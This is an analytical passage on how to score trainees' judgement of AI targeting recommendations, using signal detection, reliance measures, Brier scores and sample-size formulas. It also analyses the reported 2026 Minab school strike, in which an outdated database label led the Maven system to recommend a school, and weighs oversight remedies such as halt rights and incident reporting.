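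Overall accuracy can also favour a method that lets more of the AI's errors through. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It compared the usual method, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and another person settles any disagreement. Separate judgement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Its overall accuracy was higher because it did better when the AI was right, which was 77 per cent of the time. A targeting cell that looked only at overall accuracy could adopt separate judgement without noticing that more wrong recommendations would get through.

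### Sensitivity and bias

The simplest remedy is to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately. C accepted 87.5 per cent of the right advice and 25 per cent of the wrong advice. If a course lowers the rate for wrong advice without changing the rate for right advice, trainees have become better judges. If both rates fall, they may only have become more suspicious.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. In the version that Berger and colleagues use, H is the share of right advice that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong advice. Then:

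- sensitivity, or d′, is z(H) − z(F)
- bias, or c, is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For C, z(0.875) is 1.15 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a bias of about −0.2. A sensitivity of zero would mean C accepted right and wrong advice equally often. The negative bias means C leans slightly towards accepting advice.

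A and B have rates of 0 or 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. B's rates become 60.5/81 and 0.5/21, for a sensitivity of 2.6 and a bias of 0.7. So B seems to tell right advice from wrong better than C does, and scores lower only because B rejects too much. If the theory's assumptions hold, B could reach about 93 by accepting advice more readily, while C could not get past about 87 without learning to spot errors better. An instructor could not have told from their scores of 80 and 85 alone that they need different lessons.

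However, B's figure comes from only 20 wrong recommendations. B's true rate of accepting wrong advice could be as high as 14 per cent, which would make B no more sensitive than C. The correction also gives A a sensitivity of 0.5, although A accepted everything. This happens because there are four times as many right cases as wrong ones, so instructors should look at the uncorrected rates first.

B's caution may also be what the commander wants. When the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, a bias of zero is best if accepting a wrong recommendation does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong one does more harm than that, trainees should lean towards rejecting. The software can instead make them more willing to accept. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds that the design of an AI aid can change how much evidence people require, even when their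 accuracy stays the same, and that expertise does not protect them from this shift.

### Using the first answer

The two rates do not show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. When a trainee and the AI make the same mistake, the trainee would have made it anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record an answer before the advice appears and count only the cases in which the two disagree. They define two measures:

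- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose C's first answer was wrong in 20 of the 80 cases with right advice, and C switched in 10 of those 20. Relative AI reliance is 10/20, or 50 per cent. In the 20 cases with wrong advice, C's first answer was right in 16, and C kept it in 15. Relative self-reliance is 15/16, or 94 per cent.

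These figures show that C's larger fault is stubbornness. C accepted five wrong recommendations, but only one of them changed C's mind. C also rejected half of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. People were even more stubborn in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted correct advice 34 per cent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 per cent of the time.

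*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own predictions with the AI's. C and the AI disagreed in 36 cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 20 of them, and C was right in 25. C must therefore have used something beyond the two answers, such as the strength of the evidence in each case.

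An instructor can calculate these measures only for the half of the exercise in which trainees record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. That half has 16 sound recommendations, so a trainee whose first answer is wrong in a quarter of them gives the instructor only four cases for calculating relative AI reliance. The figure is therefore more useful for a whole class than for one person. Answering first can also change how people treat the advice, so the class's acceptance rates in the other half are a better guide to how trainees would act on duty.

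### Scoring probabilities

If trainees also state how likely each recommendation is to be right, an instructor can check for overconfidence with the Brier score. For each case, the instructor subtracts the outcome (1 if the recommendation was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the stated probability and squares the difference, then averages the squares across all cases. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

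C accepted 75 recommendations, of which 70 were right, and rejected 25, of which 10 were right. Suppose C gave the accepted ones a 93 per cent chance and the rejected ones 40 per cent, which is about how often each kind was right. C's Brier score is:

(70 × 0.07² + 5 × 0.93² + 10 × 0.6² + 15 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.107

If C had made the same decisions but stated 99 and 5 per cent, the score would have been 0.140. Someone who answered "80 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.16, because they would never distinguish good recommendations from bad. Scores also depend on how hard the cases are, so instructors should compare only people who judged the same set.

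### How many trials an evaluation needs

Suppose a unit compares a trained group with an untrained one to see whether a course cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 18 to 8 per cent, as in the trial suggested for West Point. The number of wrong recommendations that each group must judge is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.18 and p₂ = 0.08, this gives 7.84 × 0.2212 / 0.01, or about 174 wrong recommendations per group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent if the course does nothing. The 0.84 gives the evaluation an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which is known as its power. Detecting a smaller fall, from 18 to 13 per cent, takes about 820 wrong recommendations per group.

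Each trainee in the 40-case exercise meets eight planted errors, but these trials are not independent, because a credulous trainee will accept several of them. The unit therefore has to multiply the 174 trials per group that independent results would require by 1 + (8 − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. Each group then needs 37 trainees if ρ is 0.1 and 68 if it is 0.3, instead of 22. A small school could pool several classes, provided the cases and the software stay the same.

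Judging one person takes much more evidence than judging a course. If a trainee catches six of the eight errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 35 to 97 per cent. Peh and colleagues point out that scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks a person gets. By the standard formula they give, making a test k times as long raises its reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If the exercise had a reliability of 0.4, reaching 0.8 would take a test six times as long, with 48 planted errors among 240 cases, which is 17 hours of work at the same pace. The 0.4 is a guess, but the qualifying examinations that CSET proposes would probably have to be much longer than one afternoon.

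### Self-ratings, quizzes and tasks

Asking trainees how well they understand AI is much easier than testing them, but their answers may be a poor measure of what they know. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found a low correlation among 288 teachers in Taiwan, with distinct groups who overrated and underrated themselves.

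Self-ratings also predict behavior poorly. In the school workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils' self-ratings did not predict how they managed the chatbot or how well they did the task. Questions about specific habits may work better. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on how people verify and reflect on AI answers. People who scored higher on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task.

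Knowledge quizzes are a somewhat better measure than general self-ratings. One 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than people's own ratings did. But a trainee who knows that language models invent facts can still miss an invented fact at the end of a shift.

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), the closest study to military work, evaluated a US Navy robotics course. Two classes of 13 trainees took six modules on using AI. The first class took an existing test of general AI knowledge, and the second took a revised version. In both classes, scores rose on the short module quizzes but not significantly on the general test. Some of the original questions were out of date, including one that assumed people could identify an AI by making ironic remarks. In the second class, scores on data questions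 fell, even though the course had included practice with data. The course had not emphasised the test's terminology.

The second class also took a multiple-choice test built around naval scenarios. One question described a model that predicts landing gear failures, and engineers' reports too vague to check it against. Trainees had to recognise that inconsistent labels could stop the model from learning useful patterns. This scenario test predicted performance on two of three practical tasks better than the general test did. These are the correlations for the ten people with complete results:

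| Practical task | General test | Module quizzes | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Choose and label images to train a model | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Photograph and catalogue a set of images | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

In Bogart and colleagues' own correlations, the general test was the weaker predictor of the written explanations, although they write that it was the better one. With only ten people, the true value behind the 0.70 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and that is the only figure in the table that is significant by the usual test. Trainees took the scenario test only after the course, so nobody knows whether the course raised their scores. None of the tasks measured whether trainees rejected wrong advice.

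The study is still a good reason to doubt general tests, since scores on them did not change after a course that taught people something. It is weaker evidence in favor of scenario tests. A unit that wants to know whether officers catch bad recommendations should have them judge recommendations, and use quizzes only to find gaps in their knowledge.

### Cases whose truth nobody knows

The best cases for practice often come from real operations, where staff may never have found out whether the recommendation was right. Even a known outcome can mislead, as with the plans Pfaff discusses. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults.

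Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead. Relying on the AI is appropriate if, given what the person knew, the AI was more likely to be right than they were. This is fairer, but an officer who knew only that the system usually did better would accept every recommendation, like trainee A. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a rule based only on past performance cannot make the person and the AI together outperform the AI alone. Marks for process should therefore go to officers who use evidence from the case at hand.

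For the community centre, an instructor could give one mark for each of these:

- The trainee wrote down when someone collected each main item.
- The trainee traced the weapons claim to a single informant.
- The trainee found the aid agency's report in the other database.
- The trainee named the item that would change the conclusion if it were wrong.
- The trainee chose a check that could expose the error in the time available.

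Peh and colleagues also switch the AI off and ask people about the work they submitted, to check whether they understand it. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. They leave speed out of the score because scoring it would reward people who pass on the AI's output unread.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by Langer, Lazar and Baum describes the choice between simple checklists that may not work and tests with real people that take a lot of resources. A school can do some of both by trying its checklist on cases with known answers. If trainees who score five marks on it are right no more often than those who score two, the marks reflect tidy paperwork rather than better judgment, and the checklist needs rewriting.

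Two instructors should mark each case separately, without knowing how it turned out. Their rate of agreement should then be compared with the rate expected by chance. If each instructor awards 80 per cent of the marks, they would agree 68 per cent of the time even if they awarded those marks at random, so 85 per cent agreement is only 17 percentage points better than chance.

### From the exercise to operations

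Little is known about whether a good score predicts good judgement in real work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test of AI skills. So far they have tried its grading only on simulated candidates, and they have not yet compared scores with supervisors' judgements of real work. No armed force appears to have published a comparison of officers' exercise scores with their later decisions.

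A school can narrow the gap between test results and performance on duty by retesting people weeks later, near the end of a long shift, on a kind of error they have not practised. Eventually someone has to measure decisions on duty, where the easiest figures to collect are misleading. Suppose a cell accepts 900 recommendations and rejects 100, and later assessments show that 27 of the accepted ones were wrong. The error rate among accepted recommendations is 3 per cent, but nobody has checked how many of the rejected ones were correct.

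Suppose an independent team investigates a random 50 of the 100 rejected recommendations and finds that 30 were right. This suggests that about 60 of the 100 were right and 40 were wrong. The cell therefore faced about 67 wrong recommendations in all and still accepted 27 of them, or 40 per cent. It accepted 94 per cent of the right ones. The 3 per cent error rate among accepted recommendations was low mainly because the system made few mistakes.

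An audit like this adds no false information to live operations, though it takes analysts away from other work and will leave some cases unresolved. It would also test the training directly by checking whether officers who did well in the exercise accept fewer wrong recommendations on duty. Detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 officers, and more if each sees only a few wrong recommendations.

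## The Minab school strike and the limits of training

Training can improve only the parts of a decision that a trainee controls. Much of what went wrong in the US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, was outside the control of the staff who reviewed targets. Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October 2026.

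### The strike and the death toll

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The school was on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures in the neighbouring Guard compound, which suggests that planners treated the school as part of the base.

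Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Amnesty gives 156, including more than 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gives at least 165. A letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) gives at least 175, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July). A UN communication in July gave at least 168 as the total, so some accounts may have confused the number of children with the total number of dead.

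President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without giving evidence. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, as ProPublica reports. By 11 March a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States at fault. A general from outside Central Command then led a formal investigation and reportedly submitted findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was because of failures that went back years and needed further examination. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes.

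### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. Images from three years later show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The targeting database continued to list the site as military.

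In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explained that specialists designate targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but a listed target may then go unreviewed until someone considers striking it.

According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, one analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the authoritative targeting database. Other staff reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the entry. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Virginia senator Kaine (2026) writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

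Several reviews can make a record look better supported than it is if each reviewer started from the old listing, which is a form of circular reporting. Three independent reviewers who each caught half of such errors would together miss only one in eight, whereas three who all trusted the same listing could miss every one.

The last chance to correct the entry came shortly before the war. CNN's sources said that the platform for developing targets carried alerts that the intelligence was out of date. According to Common Dreams, senior officials also received messages that it "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets.

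This serious accusation rests on a few anonymous sources. The senators repeat it in their letter, but they cite press reports, so the letter does not independently confirm it. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional process that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

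### What is known about AI's part

Early accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime", a phrase Klare quotes. A week later, Semafor reported similar accounts from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. But Klare also describes a preliminary finding that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

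In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

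These accounts are compatible, since "human error" and "reliance on AI" can both describe the same mistake. The database supplied a false label, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and the recommendation may have made staff less inclined to check for themselves.

It is harder to tell whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The Guard's navy was "a top target" for US forces, according to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, so staff working by hand might well have listed the same compound. Maven's larger effect may have been to reduce the time available for doubt. Bloomberg reported that it cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and somebody might have used those hours to look at each building. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to disclose what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long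 they spent on the site and whether they opened a recent image.

### Which errors training could have prevented

The table lists the reported failures and what better training could have done about each.

| Reported failure | What was mainly missing | What training could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody updated the listing when the school separated from the base | Staff and regular rechecks | Something, if analysts had learned to compare new images with old ones |
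| The 2019 note did not reach the database | A link between the systems | Little, because the analyst had already spotted the change |
| Later reviewers kept the site as a target | Access to the note, and possibly skill | A good deal, if the reviewers had recent images |
| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Authority for anyone else to stop the strike | Little for operators, perhaps something for commanders |
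| Some staff trusted Maven too much | Skill, and probably time | Something, if they had time to check |
| No civilian harm specialist assessed the site | Specialists with a role in the process | Nothing |

The later reviews are the best argument for training. The fence and the new entrance were visible from above, and Kaine notes that publicly available data clearly showed a school. The case is much like the "outdated record" error in the 40-case exercise. But a reviewer who only had to confirm that the coordinates matched a building would have done the job correctly by approving the entry, and nobody has said publicly what the reviewers had to check.

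Even here, a short course on AI would not have been enough. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had languished as a career field for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Officers learn to recognise a converted building by studying many buildings over several years, usually alongside an experienced colleague.

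#### Access to the contrary evidence

Even a highly skilled targeting officer could not have used the database to read a note in a system that was not connected to it. A trained officer might have asked which databases the search had missed, and an engineer might have named the tool that held the note, but somebody would still have had to log in to that tool and search for the site.

The missing link kept officers from seeing the note, but it does not explain why they overlooked the school, which also appeared in images and on public maps. Training could have led an officer to those sources if there was time to open them.

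#### Time to check

Suppose a staff has a list of 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrongly listed. Untrained staff catch half of such errors when they examine a target properly, and training raises that to 80 per cent. If they have time to examine only 200 targets, chosen at random, they will on average catch one error without training and 1.6 with it. Untrained staff with time to examine all 1,000 would catch five.

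Training looks better if it also helps staff choose what to check. If trained officers used signs such as old data to pick their 200 targets, and those 200 included seven of the wrong listings, they would catch 5.6, slightly more than untrained staff would catch by checking everything. The advantage disappears if almost every record is old, because age then no longer narrows the search.

The planners had far more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The senators write that the administration spent weeks planning the war. If comparing images takes half an hour per target, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in just over three eight-hour days. Harder cases would take longer, and the same analysts had other work, but a commander could have postponed the targets that nobody had rechecked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure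 to take all feasible precautions, a legal duty that applies whatever the timetable.

#### Authority to stop a strike

If CNN's sources are right, the warnings reached commanders who had the power to act on them. An operator who had mastered every check described so far could only have told them what they already knew.

Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. If there are none, analysts trained to raise concerns will have nobody to report them to. Analysts may also hesitate for fear of harming their careers. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted the president. Cohen reports that this angered the White House and Hegseth, and that the agency's director later lost his job.

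Commanders need training too, partly in what a warning means. "Data out of date" sounds like a clerical matter. A commander understands the risk better when told that "one in five of these may no longer be what the label says", which is the earlier illustrative figure for seven-year-old records. But a commander determined to keep to the timetable could still accept that risk.

### Whether human approval means much at high speed

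In June, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They argued that keeping a "human in the loop" risks "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. They were probably speaking at the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, where witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

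Part of the critics' argument concerns how much human attention each target received. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that US forces selected ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours as they could have processed before Maven. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target received a tenth of the human attention. The software may have made that attention more productive by gathering the images and reports, but officers still had to read them.

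Defenders reply that trained staff with AI can be more careful than staff without it, because software can check every target on a list without tiring. The Decoder gives the example of a tool that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Suppose such a tool flags nine of the 10 wrong listings in the earlier example and 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones, or about 59 in total. Reviewing these at half an hour each would take about 30 hours, compared with 500 hours to check every target by hand. Trained staff who caught 80 per cent of the flagged errors would find about seven of the 10.

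The flag rates are invented, but the general point is sound and counts against the view that AI always weakens human review. Old records misled targeting staff long before Maven, and a slower process would not have removed the school from the database. The example leaves out the decision that follows a flag. At Minab, a system had reportedly already produced warnings, and commanders chose to go ahead.

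Which side is right therefore depends largely on whether a force uses the time the software saves to check the same number of targets more closely or to strike more targets. The reported figures suggest that US forces mainly used it to strike more targets on the first day. Lushenko, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), takes a position between the two sides. He calls tools like Maven strong assets but says it is imperative to have guidelines on their use and on who answers for misuse.

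### Linked databases and independent sources

Linking the databases is the most direct remedy for the lost note. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the targeting database in 2020, so the problem was known well before the war. But a link only delivers the note, so someone must also be responsible for deciding whether the analyst was right and correcting the entry. Otherwise the note will still go unread.

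Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Staff also use more open-source information and follow stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes address the right problem, but there are no public figures on how many errors they catch. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an error it flags could return in the next target list unless a person fixes the record.

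In July, House members proposed a different safeguard, a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). At Minab, the most obvious non-AI source was the targeting database, which contained the error. A commander could have complied by confirming Maven's recommendation against the same faulty record it was based on. The rule would be stronger if it required a recent source that the AI had not used.

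### Warnings and the right to halt

Software could require users to enter a reason before clearing a warning. This would have left a record of which commanders accepted the risk and why, though it would not have forced them to wait. Some might have reconsidered if they had to enter "expediency" as the reason under their own names.

Requiring a written reason for every warning is hard to sustain when there are many targets. If 1,000 targets carry the same warning and each reason takes two minutes to write, the staff will spend 33 hours writing them and will soon paste in the same sentence. It would be better to require a reason only where the record is old and civilians may be nearby, and to block anyone from dismissing warnings in bulk. A second officer, outside the team under pressure to fill the list, could read the reasons before the strike.

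A right to halt would go further by letting an analyst or operator hold a target until someone resolves a specific doubt. It would cause some delay. If five people handle each target and each wrongly holds 1 per cent of sound ones, together they will hold about 49 in every 1,000 sound targets. A few hours rarely matter for a building that has been on a list for years, but they may matter a great deal for a mobile missile launcher. A force could therefore give staff a stronger right to halt strikes on fixed sites.

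The right would also have to bind senior officers. If the commander who wants the strike can lift the hold alone, that commander can bypass it, as commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings at Minab. One solution is to take the target off that day's list automatically unless an officer outside the strike's chain of command agrees that the doubt is resolved. Analysts who use the right in good faith would need protection from punishment, even when they turn out to be wrong.

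Just Security reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to train staff to question, override or disengage the outputs of military AI. That is closer to what operators need than a general introduction to AI. However, the training would not oblige commanders to listen when operators question an output. Just Security also notes that none of the several Senate proposals on the subject describes what effective training should contain or how much time operators need for a proper review.

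The House version would extend the Pentagon's autonomy directive to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. This would close much of the gap that leaves Maven's users outside the directive's training rules. Congress usually votes on a compromise between the House and Senate versions in December or January. Putting the rules in law would help because the executive can change or waive a directive without asking Congress, as Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal.

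### AI officers and incident reporting

Each targeting cell could also designate an AI officer to track the system's gaps and recent changes. At Minab, such an officer might have warned the cell that Maven was repeating old labels. But if the officer reports to the commander who sets the pace, the warning could be ignored as the others were. A separate proposal by Senator Adam Schiff would make one commander legally accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. That would give the commander a reason to heed warnings, but it would not improve the data.

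The Senate version includes a repository of failures in autonomous weapons and military AI, and the House version includes a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. A proposed House amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require a report on the errors of AI tools, including false positives and false negatives.

How useful these are will depend on how they define a failure. At Minab, Maven may have worked as designed, recommending a site that the official database listed as military. A repository limited to technical faults could leave the case out. Just Security finds that few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of failures in how people and machines work together, such as over-reliance. The repository should also include near misses, because people can learn the same lesson, without any deaths, from a case where an analyst removes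 a school from a list at the last minute.

Central Command has so far withheld the lessons of the strike. CNN's sources said it "locked down" what investigators learned from interviewing the staff involved, so that only a handful of officers could see it while US strikes continued. By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed DIA review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was intended to replace that review. Until instructors can see the details, they cannot build an exercise on them.

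### Civilian harm staff

Specialists in civilian harm look for the evidence that a targeting staff is least likely to seek, such as a playground beside a barracks. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026), and the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian harm records. The Pentagon's watchdog found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures to reduce civilian harm (The Intercept, *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026).

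The center was not a targeting cell, but its size helps illustrate the effect of the cuts. Nine people doing nothing but assessing targets, and spending 20 minutes on each, could assess 216 in an eight-hour day. Forty people could assess 960, close to the number of targets that US forces struck on the first day. Having more civilian harm specialists would make a difference only if they had access to the target list before the strikes and the right to place a hold.

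The Pentagon is also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. It could help a small team do more checks, such as searching local websites for schools and clinics near a target. But if it draws on the same databases as Maven, it will repeat the same errors, and staff may mistake the matching results for independent confirmation.
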